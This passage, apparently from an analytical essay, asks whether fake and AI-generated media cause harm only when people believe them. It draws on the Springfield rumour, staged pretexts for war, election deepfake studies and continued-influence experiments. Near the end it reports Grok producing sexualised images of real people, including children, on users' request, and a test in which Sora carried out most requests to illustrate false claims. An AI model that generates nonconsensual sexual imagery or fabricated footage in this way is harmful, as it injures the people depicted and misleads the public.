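- *9 September.* JD Vance, Trump's running mate, wrote that people had "had their pets abducted and eaten". The city said it had no credible reports of this. Elon Musk posted an AI image of a cat and a duck with the caption "save them!", which had 93 million views within days.
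- *10 September.* Vance wrote that the rumours might "turn out to be false" but told people to "keep the cat memes flowing". Trump posted AI images about the story, then repeated the claim in a televised debate with Kamala Harris.
- *12 September.* City Hall received a bomb threat. Trump posted more AI images, including one of a cat with a sign that read "KAMALA HATES ME."

PolitiFact reported that the mayor told the Washington Post the threat used hateful language about immigrants and Haitians. By 16 September the authorities had received at least 33 threats. None was genuine, but schools, clinics and grocery stores had to close or evacuate.

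The events are well documented, but the motives behind them are not. Vance had reason to doubt the story. According to Axios' *Vance's zero-shame strategy* (2024), Springfield's city manager says he told one of Vance's staff on 9 September that the claims were baseless. Vance later told CNN that he would "create stories" if that was what it took to make the media notice Americans' suffering. Critics took this as a confession, but he said in the same interview that he meant creating media attention. He may have thought the story could be true and not cared much whether it was.

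The images were not meant to prove anything. In *Not-so-innocent ‘cat memes’*, Tuquero (2024) found that commenters mostly discussed the story behind them. One wrote that he did not care whether a video was AI because it was "too cute", while another demanded to know why the people who ate pets were not in prison. Two of the experts Tuquero interviewed said it was hard to tell whether the images had led to any threats. One of them, Whitney Phillips, said the success of anti-immigrant rhetoric creates "permission structures" for others to join in.

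It is not clear that the people who made the threats had any quarrel with Haitians. The governor's office said the "vast majority" of the threats came from abroad, but officials did not name a country or say how they knew, according to ABC News' *What to know about the threats in Springfield, Ohio, after false claims*. A foreign hoaxer could have chosen Springfield because it was in the news, without believing that anybody had eaten a cat. The threats did require some belief from the people who received them, but very little, because a head teacher who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of a bomb will still send the children home.

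Hostility to Haitians in Springfield was older than the rumour. According to a lawsuit filed by the city, the neo-Nazi group Blood Tribe began a campaign of intimidation there in July 2024 and described the immigrants as an "invasion" (WYSO, 2025). So the group would almost certainly have harassed Haitians without the rumour. It is much less likely that 33 bomb threats would have arrived within days if nobody had spread the story about pets. The AI images seem to have mattered least, because the rumour was already spreading as a screenshot and Trump repeated it to 67 million viewers. The images may have brought it more attention, but a real photograph of a kitten could have done that too.

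### When governments cite a fake

Governments can check a report more thoroughly than a crowd can before acting on it, but they do not always do so. In April 2015, police in Baltimore heard a rumour of a violent "purge" at a shopping mall, which had spread among school students on Twitter. Dozens of officers in riot gear met 75 to 100 students there, and a fight broke out. CityLab suggests that the police response did more than the rumour to escalate the violence. The officers seem to have believed the rumour, and they probably would not have been waiting at the mall at that time without it.

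At the other extreme, a government may decide to act and then fabricate a justification. In August 1939, Hitler told his generals that he would provide a propaganda reason for invading Poland, and that it did not matter whether it was plausible. On the night before the invasion, SS men staged a Polish attack on a German radio station at Gleiwitz. The army already had its orders, so the invasion would have begun at the same time without the staged attack.

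On 3 February 2022, American officials accused Russia of planning something similar. They said it intended to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, and use the film as grounds for an invasion. The State Department's spokesman would not show reporters any evidence. No such film appeared, perhaps because the warning had spoiled the plan or because Russia had dropped it. Russia invaded on 24 February anyway, so the film was evidently not necessary for the invasion. It is harder to say whether it would have increased support for the war among Russians or among foreign governments that wanted an excuse to stay neutral.

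It can be hard to tell whether a leader believes false footage or is using it as a pretext. In September 2025, a Fox News report on protests in Portland, Oregon, included clips of much larger unrest there in 2020. The next day Trump described what he had seen on television and talked about sending troops, and later that month he ordered them in. He told NBC he had asked Oregon's governor whether the pictures on television differed from what was happening. A federal judge temporarily blocked the deployment in October, finding that Trump's view of the city was "simply untethered to the facts".

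Trump had already sent troops to Los Angeles and Washington that summer, so he might well have sent them to another city run by Democrats regardless of what Fox News showed. Protesters had also been gathering outside Portland's immigration building since June. But the old clips may explain why he chose Portland, and why he did so that month. If he thought the clips were new, one viewer's false belief was enough to mobilise soldiers.

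The order of events makes the South African case clearer. In May 2025, Trump showed South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, a printed article in the Oval Office and said that a picture in it showed the burial of white farmers. The picture came from a Reuters video of aid workers moving body bags in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Trump may have believed his claim. But he had ordered a halt to aid for South Africa in February, and the first white South Africans to receive refugee status under the same order had landed in the United States nine days before the meeting. The picture could not have caused either decision, though it may have helped to win support for them afterwards.

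Russia again offered doubtful footage as grounds for an attack in the winter of 2025–26. In December it said that Ukraine had launched 91 drones at one of Vladimir Putin's residences, and its defence ministry released a video of drone wreckage lying in snow. Ukraine denied the attack. Even if the wreckage was real, the video could not show where the drone had been heading. In January 2026 Russia fired an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at western Ukraine and called it retaliation. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities regularly, so it would almost certainly have carried out some strike that month anyway. It is not publicly known whether it would have used that missile without the residence claim.

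## How much realism matters: cheap fakes and openly artificial images

If a fake can do harm only when somebody believes it, more realistic fakes should usually do more harm, because they will convince more people. But finding that a crude fake does as much damage as a polished one would not be enough to show that belief is unnecessary, because people may have believed both. Researchers would also have to show that the crude fake convinced fewer people.

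### Eight missing seconds

A fake made with simple techniques can still look perfect. In 2019, deepfakes took more computing power to make than any other kind of manipulation, so Paris and Donovan put them at one end of a spectrum, with techniques almost anyone could use, such as speeding up a recording, towards the other. They also argued that no recording counts as evidence by itself: "Media requires social work for it to be considered as evidence." They worried that a few experts would end up deciding for everyone else what is true.

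A clip from India's 2024 general election shows how little fabrication a cheap fake may need. In the 17-second clip, the home minister, Amit Shah, seems to promise that his party, the BJP, will abolish "reservations" (quotas in government jobs and education) for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. These three groups make up most of the population. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the clip to a speech Shah gave in Telangana state in April 2023. In the speech, he promised to abolish reservations for Muslims, which he called unconstitutional, and said that the right to reservations belonged to those three groups.

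Someone had cut out the eight seconds in which Shah mentioned Muslims, according to SM Hoax Slayer's *Amit Shah’s Doctored Video on Reservation Goes Viral Amid Lok Sabha Elections*, so the sentence jumped from "unconstitutional" to "SC, ST" and "OBC". The Telangana branch of the opposition Congress party posted the clip, with a caption urging members of these groups who worked for the BJP to watch it and then decide how to vote, but later deleted the post. Another user's post of the clip had more than 67,000 views.

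Every frame of the clip is genuine and the voice is Shah's, so a viewer who looked for signs of AI would have found none. Nor is the clip evidence that fakes can do harm without being believed. Its caption addressed people who stood to lose their quotas, and they had no reason to worry unless they thought Shah had said what they heard. Research that compares cheap fakes with deepfakes is therefore not comparing unconvincing fakes with convincing ones.

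People also mistake cheap fakes for AI-generated ones, which distorts counts of AI incidents. The OECD's *Jharkhand Congress Account Withheld Over Amit Shah Deepfake Video* (2024), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the harm to "AI-generated deepfake content", although the forger only needed to cut the video.

### What people use political AI media for

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that 39 of 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections were not meant to deceive anyone. The cases came from a worldwide list compiled by the magazine WIRED. Kapoor and Narayanan classed a case as deceptive if, for example, someone had made a candidate appear to say something he had not said. They classed parody, openly translated speeches and chatbots' mistakes as non-deceptive.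 Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the videos turned out to feature a hired actor and use no AI. They also cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, which found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes among false stories about the 2024 US election.

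These figures are about intent, so they are of little use for measuring harm. A savage parody counts as non-deceptive, and so does a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date. The list also includes only cases that somebody noticed, and a video that millions watched counts the same as one that hardly anyone saw.

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, asked people in the business. They interviewed 72 people for a total of 64 hours, 35 of them in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its general election. The Taiwanese interviewees worked against propaganda, as fact-checkers, journalists or officials. The Indian ones also included influencers, political consultants and others who made it. Daepp and colleagues sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether they flattered or attacked the politician, and by whether the use of AI was obvious:

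| Name | Portrayal | Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft fake | Flattering | Obvious | Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as a dancing rapper |
| Auth fake | Flattering | Hidden | A speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's permission |
| Deep roast | Mocking | Obvious | Two opposition leaders in a Bollywood scene about the characters' failures |
| Deepfake | Damaging | Hidden | An American congressman's speech with altered words |

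Their definition of "deepfake" is narrower than usual because it excludes flattering fakes. The interviewees had expected this kind to dominate but saw relatively few.

Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious on purpose. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had made one image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial. He said those who understood the message "do not care whether the image is real". Some creators feared prosecution. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, thought his business was finished when a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna led the prime minister to call for a ban. He later put a visible watermark on his work. Others feared for their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded a marketing firm, said nobody would hire him again if he did "something shady".

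The interviews are good evidence of why these creators avoid realism, though people with reputations and clients to protect will naturally describe their work as honest. The interviews are much weaker evidence that cartoonish images persuade voters. Shrivastav may be right that his audience did not care, but Daepp and colleagues interviewed experts and creators and did not study the audience. They also did not interview creators in Taiwan, where the main suspects included foreign governments and anonymous troll groups, who have less to fear from the law or from clients.

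Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, measured how common AI images were on social media in the week of the vote. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025. A detector they had trained on about five million images flagged 5.9 per cent as AI-generated. The rate was 7.9 per cent on X and 2.2 per cent on Bluesky. It was 9.2 per cent among right-leaning users and 3.9 per cent among left-leaning ones.

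The detector makes mistakes. When the researchers tried it on 1,220 images that they had checked by hand, it caught 77.9 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the real pictures. If p is the true proportion of AI images, then

0.779p + 0.008(1 − p) = 0.059

which makes p about 6.6 per cent. So the published figure is slightly too low overall, but about one in eight of the flagged images would be real. On Bluesky, where AI images were rarer, it would be more than one in three.

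A second AI model sorted the flagged images into seven categories by their apparent purpose. Just under half were harmless political jokes and symbols or had nothing to do with politics. The rest attacked people, promoted a party, suggested a conspiracy, expressed hatred of a group or imitated news photographs. All the AI images received 0.5 per cent of views on X, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1 per cent.

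One result favours the view that belief matters. Images that imitated news photographs were less common, but they drew more views than most other categories, including attacks and hate. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from a few credible fabrications rather than from a large volume of fakes. However, the harmless and non-political images drew even more views, and view counts measure belief no better than share counts do.

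The Canadian count also covered only still images, and AI may be far more common in video. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 TikTok results for each of 13 hashtags, such as #trump and #health, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter contained AI imagery, and only about half of those carried a label. Across TikTok and Instagram, more than 80 per cent of the AI content was photorealistic, so the cartoonish style that Indian consultants preferred is not typical everywhere.

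### Deepfakes compared with text, audio and cheap fakes

Researchers can test whether realism makes a fake more harmful by showing people the same falsehood in several formats. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted in the autumn of 2020 with 5,724 Americans. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a written story or a sketch by an impersonator.

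The video and the text each deceived 42 per cent of people and the audio deceived 44 per cent, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people dislike Warren a little more than the audio or text did, but the difference was not significant. An ordinary attack advertisement hurt people's opinion of her about as much as the video did.

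People believed the formats about equally, and the formats did about equal damage, as we would expect if harm depended on belief. The experiment therefore undermines the assumption that video is especially convincing, but not the link between belief and harm. The attack advertisement is harder to reconcile with the view that harm depends on belief, because it hurt Warren without any invented scandal. However, viewers may have believed what it said about her.

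In a second experiment, the same participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21 per cent recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 per cent recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. A fake of a shocking event would do the most damage if people believed it, but it is also the kind they are least likely to believe, however realistic it looks.

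The deepfakes in these experiments are now six years old. *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) tested newer fakes on 443 people in Ireland. A first-year undergraduate made the best fakes he could with tools he found online, depicting invented scandals about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 per cent of participants falsely remembered the scandal after reading about it, 14 per cent after an audio or video fake, and 25 per cent after a better video made with a paid service.

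This is some evidence that realism produces belief, since a false memory is a kind of false belief. But the audio reduced people's willingness to vote for Harris by 31 per cent and the paid video by 23 per cent, although the audio had planted fewer false memories. With 443 people divided between so many versions, the difference between audio and video could easily be due to chance. The researchers' own summary also gives a lower figure for the largest reduction, 20 per cent. None of the fakes affected McDonald's support.

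More recent experiments also find no general advantage for AI. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims about the disappearance of flight MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The claims came as text, AI-generated still images or real video with a false context. Visual versions did not consistently outperform text. The exception was a cheap fake, the real video shown out of context, which was more credible and engaging on Ukraine, according to a summary of the study. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on how to present scenarios in international relations research, compared an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text and a long text with AI images. The video did not produce the strongest emotional response.

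*Beyond Credibility* comes closer to separating belief from harm. In this experiment, 802 people saw the same politician give the same false message in a deepfake, a cheap fake or a real video out of context. Participants did not find the deepfake or the cheap fake very credible, but both left them with a false impression, and the deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician. So a video can do harm even when viewers do not find it very credible. The harm may still depend on belief, because viewers who distrust a video can come to accept its message.

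Current video generators produce convincing footage. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could distinguish real footage from silent clips of everyday scenes made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. In November 2025, 973 Americans each judged 18 clips, half of them artificial. They were right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though they knew that some of the clips were fake. Overconfident participants were more willing to share the videos. But the clips showed scenes such as cooking and melting glaciers, so the study measures how well people spot AI, not how much damage a political fake would do.

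Better fakes do not necessarily convince more people, because people also become more suspicious. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* describes a synthesis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The more recent studies in that synthesis found that people increasingly trusted false text written by AI but were increasingly sceptical of fake images and video. Some of that scepticism may be a response to obvious errors in earlier fakes, in which case it will protect people less as those errors disappear. A more direct test would show people the same false event made with old and new tools, and measure both how many believed it and how it affected the person shown.

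### The White House's altered photograph

In January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minneapolis, over a church protest against immigration enforcement. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong looks resolute. The White House then posted the same photograph, altered to show her crying. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" (Fortune, 2026). Her lawyer said she had been "calm and composed" (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying*, 2026).

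The image was highly realistic and had no watermark or notice, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. The Intercept (2026) found that Google's detector first identified the image as altered with Google's AI, then classified it as authentic in a later test.

White House officials did not claim that the picture was real. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, replied to critics on X that "the memes will continue". David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said this seemed to be an attempt to pass the image off as a joke and so protect the White House from criticism (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*). He found the image's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoonish AI images the administration had posted before.

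The White House could hardly claim an honest mistake, because a cabinet member had already posted the original picture. Its officials instead implied that nobody was supposed to believe the White House's version. That excuse is much weaker for a realistic image accompanying news of a real arrest than it would be for a cartoon.

Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who praised the White House's social media team, gave Huamani a fuller defence. He said people who spend their lives online would "instantly recognize it as a meme", while their grandparents might think it looked real and ask them about it. He saw the reaction as an advantage because it helps a post spread. Henry was therefore conceding that some viewers would be deceived, or at least confused.

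The picture could therefore harm Levy Armstrong in two ways. Viewers who knew it was fake could enjoy her humiliation, as they could have with a cartoon. Those who thought it was real would also believe that she had broken down, which a cartoon could not have convinced them of. Her own video of the arrest, released the next day, could correct that false belief, but it had nothing to correct for viewers who already knew the picture was fake.

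Opponents of the administration have their own ambiguous fakes, including many AI videos of people shouting or throwing food at immigration officers. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks such videos, told Huamani that some viewers may treat them as "fan fiction", but he thinks most people cannot tell the videos are fake.

### Whether cheaper fakes make a difference

If people share falsehoods because they want them, producing more of them may have little effect. Communication researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were exaggerated. Daepp and colleagues count them among those who think demand for misinformation is already saturated. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* also argues that commentators have overestimated AI's influence on election results.

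Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people look for material that fits their view of the world, and that the most receptive audience for a false story already agrees with its message. These people examine the story less critically, and may even spread it knowing that it is false. People who don't already agree are hard to convince, however good the fake is, so extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan think the argument applies best to close contests in polarised countries, where every party can already reach its voters.

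Suppose 1,000 partisans each look at ten false posts a day. If AI increases the number of such posts from 10,000 to 100,000, they will still look at ten each, but they may see different ones. If each new post does twice as much harm as the one it replaces, the total harm doubles even though nobody sees more posts. So the argument from demand holds only if AI fakes are no more harmful than the posts they replace. The experiments on different formats support this assumption for belief, but they did not test whether an AI fake makes a better excuse.

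Synthetic media might make a difference partly because it can be made quickly. Daepp and colleagues found that deceptive fakes of politicians appeared mainly in short periods when people did not yet know what had happened, such as during a border clash or the media blackout before an election. A person who wants to blame a minority for this morning's crime needs a video today and may not have suitable footage to edit. But old footage is often good enough, and some false stories need no footage at all. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the rumour about pets in Springfield or the false claims about hurricane relief.

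AI also makes it easier to tailor a message. Creators in India adapted videos to their audience's caste and occupation, and consultants used AI to work in languages they did not speak. Propagandists can reword one message hundreds of times so that it seems to come from hundreds of people. Daepp and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to see a genuine consensus in varied posts than in identical copies. This could make a false story more useful as social cover, because onlookers will more readily accept that someone was honestly mistaken if many others seem to have made the same mistake. The experiments on social cover did not test this.

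The case for vividness is weaker because plain text performs well in experiments. But researchers usually make participants look at every item, whereas people on social media choose where to stop scrolling. A video that is no more persuasive than text could still have more influence because more people watch it, as Tech Policy Press reports from a study of genuine political videos.

Cost may affect who can make a fake more than how many fakes people see. In January 2024, a robocall using a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. Kapoor and Narayanan counter that a human impersonator could have made it about as easily. A campaign can easily spend a few hundred dollars on a fake, but that price would deter most people who are merely angry.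 Since then, video has become nearly as easy to fake as audio. NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* describes a test in which the video generator refused only four of 20 requests to illustrate false claims.

Daepp and colleagues think that both sides of this dispute overlook the risks to the person who makes a fake. They argue that damaging political deepfakes remained rare in India and Taiwan mainly because local creators feared prosecution and disgrace. Fake pornography and fraudulent advertisements became common as the tools improved, because the people who make them seldom have a public reputation to lose. Fraud requires a victim who believes the fake, but cheaper tools also increased the number of pornographic deepfakes, which don't require belief.

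## What a fake does when everyone knows it is fake

Viewers who know a video is fake may still think worse of the person in it. That person may also suffer because the fake exists, even if it changes nobody's opinion. Psychologists have tested the effect on viewers in a few experiments. Philosophers, regulators and lawmakers have paid more attention to the harm to the person shown, especially when the fake is sexual.

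### A confession that nobody made

Information often keeps affecting people's judgement after they learn and accept that it is false, which psychologists call continued influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested for this effect.

In a November 2022 experiment, 175 Americans learned about a fictional local government official called John Carter. Seventy-five of them watched a one-minute deepfake, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which Carter admitted taking a bribe. Just beforehand, they read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", with an explanation of the word. The other 100, a control group, saw no warning and watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

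Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake. They used the same scale to rate whether the video was a deepfake, and explained both answers in their own words.

Participants who had read the warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Some of them did not believe the warning, but even among the 52 who said the video was a deepfake, 28 concluded that Carter was guilty because of what he said in it.

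The researchers repeated the experiment in April 2023 with 275 Americans, some of whom saw a real version of the video or a vaguer warning. In September 2024 they showed 223 people in Britain a video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Each time, about half of those who accepted that the video was fake relied on it anyway:

| Experiment | Accepted that the video was fake | Still relied on it to find guilt | Comparison group that found guilt from the video |
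|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) | 12.0% of 100 people who could not hear the confession |
| 2 | 47 | 21 (44.7%) | 10.4% of 48 people who could not hear the confession |
| 3 | 30 | 15 (50.0%) | 83.3% of 60 people who saw a real video without a warning |

The third experiment had no control group, so it cannot show how many people would have suspected Palmer without hearing her confess. In the second experiment, 19 of the 47 had read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist and had decided for themselves that this video was fake.

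The published averages also show how much difference it made to accept that the video was fake. In the third experiment, the 50 people who saw the fake with a warning gave an average guilt rating of 1.04, and the 30 of them who accepted that it was fake gave 0.67. The other 20 must therefore have averaged

(50 × 1.04 − 30 × 0.67) / 20 ≈ 1.6

In the second experiment, the same calculation gives 0.43 for people who thought the video was fake and about 1.1 for the rest. So people who recognised a fake discounted it, though not completely. But in the first experiment both groups averaged 0.87, as if it made no difference whether the confession was real.

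One possible reason is that participants were answering a question about a story. Carter does not exist, so they were judging a fictional man by a video that was fake within the fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky defend their method by pointing out that film audiences readily judge a character guilty although they know the film is invented. But some participants may likewise have treated the video as a short film about a corrupt official. In that case, "guilty" was a reasonable description of the character, and their answers are weak evidence of how they would treat a fake of a real neighbour. The researchers cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested confusion about what was fictional.

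The experiments' figures also count "maybe yes" as "yes", both on whether the video was fake and on whether the man in it was guilty. Someone who thinks the video may be fake and the man may be guilty is not making a mistake. The experiments would be more convincing if they reported separately on people who were certain that the video was fake.

Whether people think a video is real may not predict well how much weight they give it. In the second experiment, the general reminder that deepfakes exist cut the average guilt rating for the fake from 2.14 to 0.73. But people who read the reminder were no more likely to call the video a deepfake than people who read nothing.

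### The only name in the story

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in two much larger experiments, recruiting 1,250 people in Britain for each (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*). Clark and Lewandowsky were among the researchers, so this is not an independent replication.

Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run in which an unknown driver seriously injured a woman. About 1,000 of them then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview. In it, a witness said she had recognised the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. Roughly half of these viewers first read a warning that the video was a suspected deepfake. In both experiments, the warned viewers thought Whittaker was less likely to be guilty than the unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had not seen the video did.

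In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to discredit the witness. A voiceover introduced her to some viewers as a respected doctor and to others as a publicity-seeker with convictions for fraud. On viewers who had read the warning and heard about the fraud, the video still had about half the effect it had on those who had read no warning and been told she was a respected doctor.

Only the video indicated which driver had hit the woman. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning left a gap in the story by discrediting the video without offering another culprit. People may find an incomplete explanation so uncomfortable that they return to the one they have rejected. This would also explain why corrections often repair someone's general reputation, where no event is left unexplained.

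A simpler explanation is that participants still thought the accusation might be true. The warning was only that the content was "likely to be false". Suppose 10,000 people could have been driving the car. Before seeing the video, a participant with no other evidence should think there is a one in 10,000 chance that Whittaker was driving. If she then thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the witness is real and correct, she should raise her estimate to about 10 per cent. She can therefore take the warning seriously and still have good reason to think it more likely than the control group does that Whittaker was driving.

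The scoring exaggerated the effect in the first experiment, because half of each participant's score came from written summaries. A summary that did not mention Whittaker scored −3, and one that mentioned unconfirmed claims about a politician scored 0. Control participants had never heard the accusation, so viewers could score higher than the control group just by reporting it accurately. This cannot explain the whole result, since the second experiment used only ratings and showed the same effect.

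### Reputations after a fact-check

Real politicians are a better test than fictional ones because participants cannot treat them as characters in a story. In 2021 the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and three colleagues studied more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, and published the results as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. The researchers questioned participants at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

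Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found deepfakes of two politicians much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of both politicians after watching them. Some participants read a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video, which made them believe the video even less but did not repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage had faded on its own by the end of the week.

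The failure of the fact-check is some of the best evidence that a fake can do harm without belief. Suppose the damage to a politician's reputation is

D = kb + a

where b is the proportion of viewers who believe the video, k is the damage that comes from believing it, and a is the damage it does regardless of belief. If a were zero, then halving belief would halve the damage. The fact-check reduced belief but not the damage, which suggests that a accounts for much of it. The inference would be weaker if the fact-check reduced belief only slightly, because a small improvement in reputation would be hard to detect.

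Americans who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her but did not find it any more believable, which also suggests that a fake can do harm without being believed. However, the damage was greatest among people who had previously supported the politician. This may be because some of them suspected the video was real, but their ratings also had further to fall than those of opponents, which were already low.

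It is unclear how much a drop that fades within a week matters. It could matter a lot if the fake appeared just before an election, or if people saw similar ones every few days. But Petrova notes that the participants' political beliefs did not change. They did not become more sympathetic to the rioters after hearing Pelosi apparently defend them.

### Associations and traces of belief

Harris's argument in *Video on demand* would explain why a fact-check can change what people believe about a video without changing how they feel about the politician in it. He argues that seeing a person do something strengthens the mental association between the two. A viewer may reject the video because she distrusts whoever posted it, but the images are just as vivid as they would be if she trusted the source, and the scene comes to mind the next time she sees the politician.

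Harris compares these associations to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls *alief*, an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. For example, someone standing on a glass floor high above a canyon may tremble even though they know it is safe. Harris does not claim that the associations are aliefs, since his argument does not depend on it. He cites an obviously edited video of Joe Biden that Trump shared before the 2020 election as an example of how a fake can damage a politician's image without deceiving anyone.

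The experiments on Carter and Whittaker do not test this argument very well, because judgments of guilt are themselves beliefs. A participant who says that Carter may have taken a bribe rejects the recording but still partly believes the claim, much as Amy Kremer gave up the puppy picture but still believed what it illustrated. A critic who thinks harm always requires belief can therefore accept every figure in the table. The results contradict only the narrower view that people must think a recording is genuine before it can affect them.

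The cases of Pelosi and Buma are harder for the critic to explain. Their reputations suffered even though viewers doubted the videos and a fact-check increased those doubts. But an average can include a minority who were fooled, and people who thought a video was probably fake may still have thought it revealed something true about the politician.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving participants no reason to doubt that a video is fake. They could show a fake video of a real man, then a confession from its maker and proof that the man was in another country that day. They could also pay participants for correct answers about what had happened. If participants answered correctly but were still less willing to hire him or sit next to him, the video would have harmed him even though they didn't believe it. At present, a trace of belief explains the guilt ratings at least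 as well as association does, while association better explains the results for the politicians.

### Sexual deepfakes and Grok

Sexual deepfakes can injure someone even if viewers think no worse of her. In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for sexualised pictures of real people. X had just added a button for editing any image on the site, including photographs posted by other people. Users could also tag Grok's account in a public conversation, and it would reply with the picture.

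The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) assesses whether the companies broke the country's privacy law for businesses. It cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about three million sexualised deepfakes between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. The commissioner did not endorse any number. X said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada.

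Anyone who read one of these conversations could see a user ask for the picture and Grok supply it, so they were unlikely to mistake it for a photograph. Someone could still have saved the picture and passed it off as real elsewhere, but the commissioner's findings, published in June 2026, do not depend on anyone having been fooled. The commissioner concluded that a picture of an identifiable person is that person's personal information, whether or not what it shows is real. A company therefore needs the person's consent to use their photograph to make such a picture.

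Canadian law generally requires express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not expect it to be used in this way, or if there is a meaningful risk of significant harm. The commissioner found that all three applied, since someone who posts a holiday photograph does not expect a stranger to turn it into pornography. The companies had no process for obtaining consent. They argued that obtaining it was up to the users, who were making the pictures for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool and were running it as a business. The commissioner also found that a reasonable person would consider it inappropriate to offer a service that makes these pictures without checking for consent.

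xAI's own rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people. The companies disagreed with the findings, but added further safeguards and agreed to an annual outside audit. They refused to suspend the image generator. The commissioner concluded that they had not shown that the safeguards worked, and left the case unresolved. After the investigation, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, called for powers to fine companies and order them to comply.

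Some of the harms in the findings, including blackmail, damage to a person's reputation and the loss of a job, can involve a deceived viewer. An employer might reject an applicant because he thinks a picture is real, but he might also know it is fake and prefer someone whose name does not bring up pornography in a search. A blackmailer can threaten a woman with a picture everyone will recognise as fake if she can't bear the thought of her colleagues looking at it.

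Psychological harm still requires a belief, because a woman who never learns of the picture cannot be distressed by it. The belief that distresses her is her own true belief that the picture exists and that strangers are looking at it. They already know it is fake, and telling them so would not make her feel much better.

### Domination, forced speech and false memories

Rini and Cohen describe three kinds of injury to the person in a deepfake, and these differ in how much they depend on belief.

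Rini and Cohen call sexual deepfakes *virtual domination*. On the Reddit forum where deepfakes began, men requested videos of particular actresses performing particular acts. They argue that this treats a woman as a toy that does whatever its owner wants. Neither she nor the pornographic performer whose body is used has any say in what the video shows. The men want a specific woman, which suggests that power over her is part of the appeal. None of this requires anyone to think the video is real.

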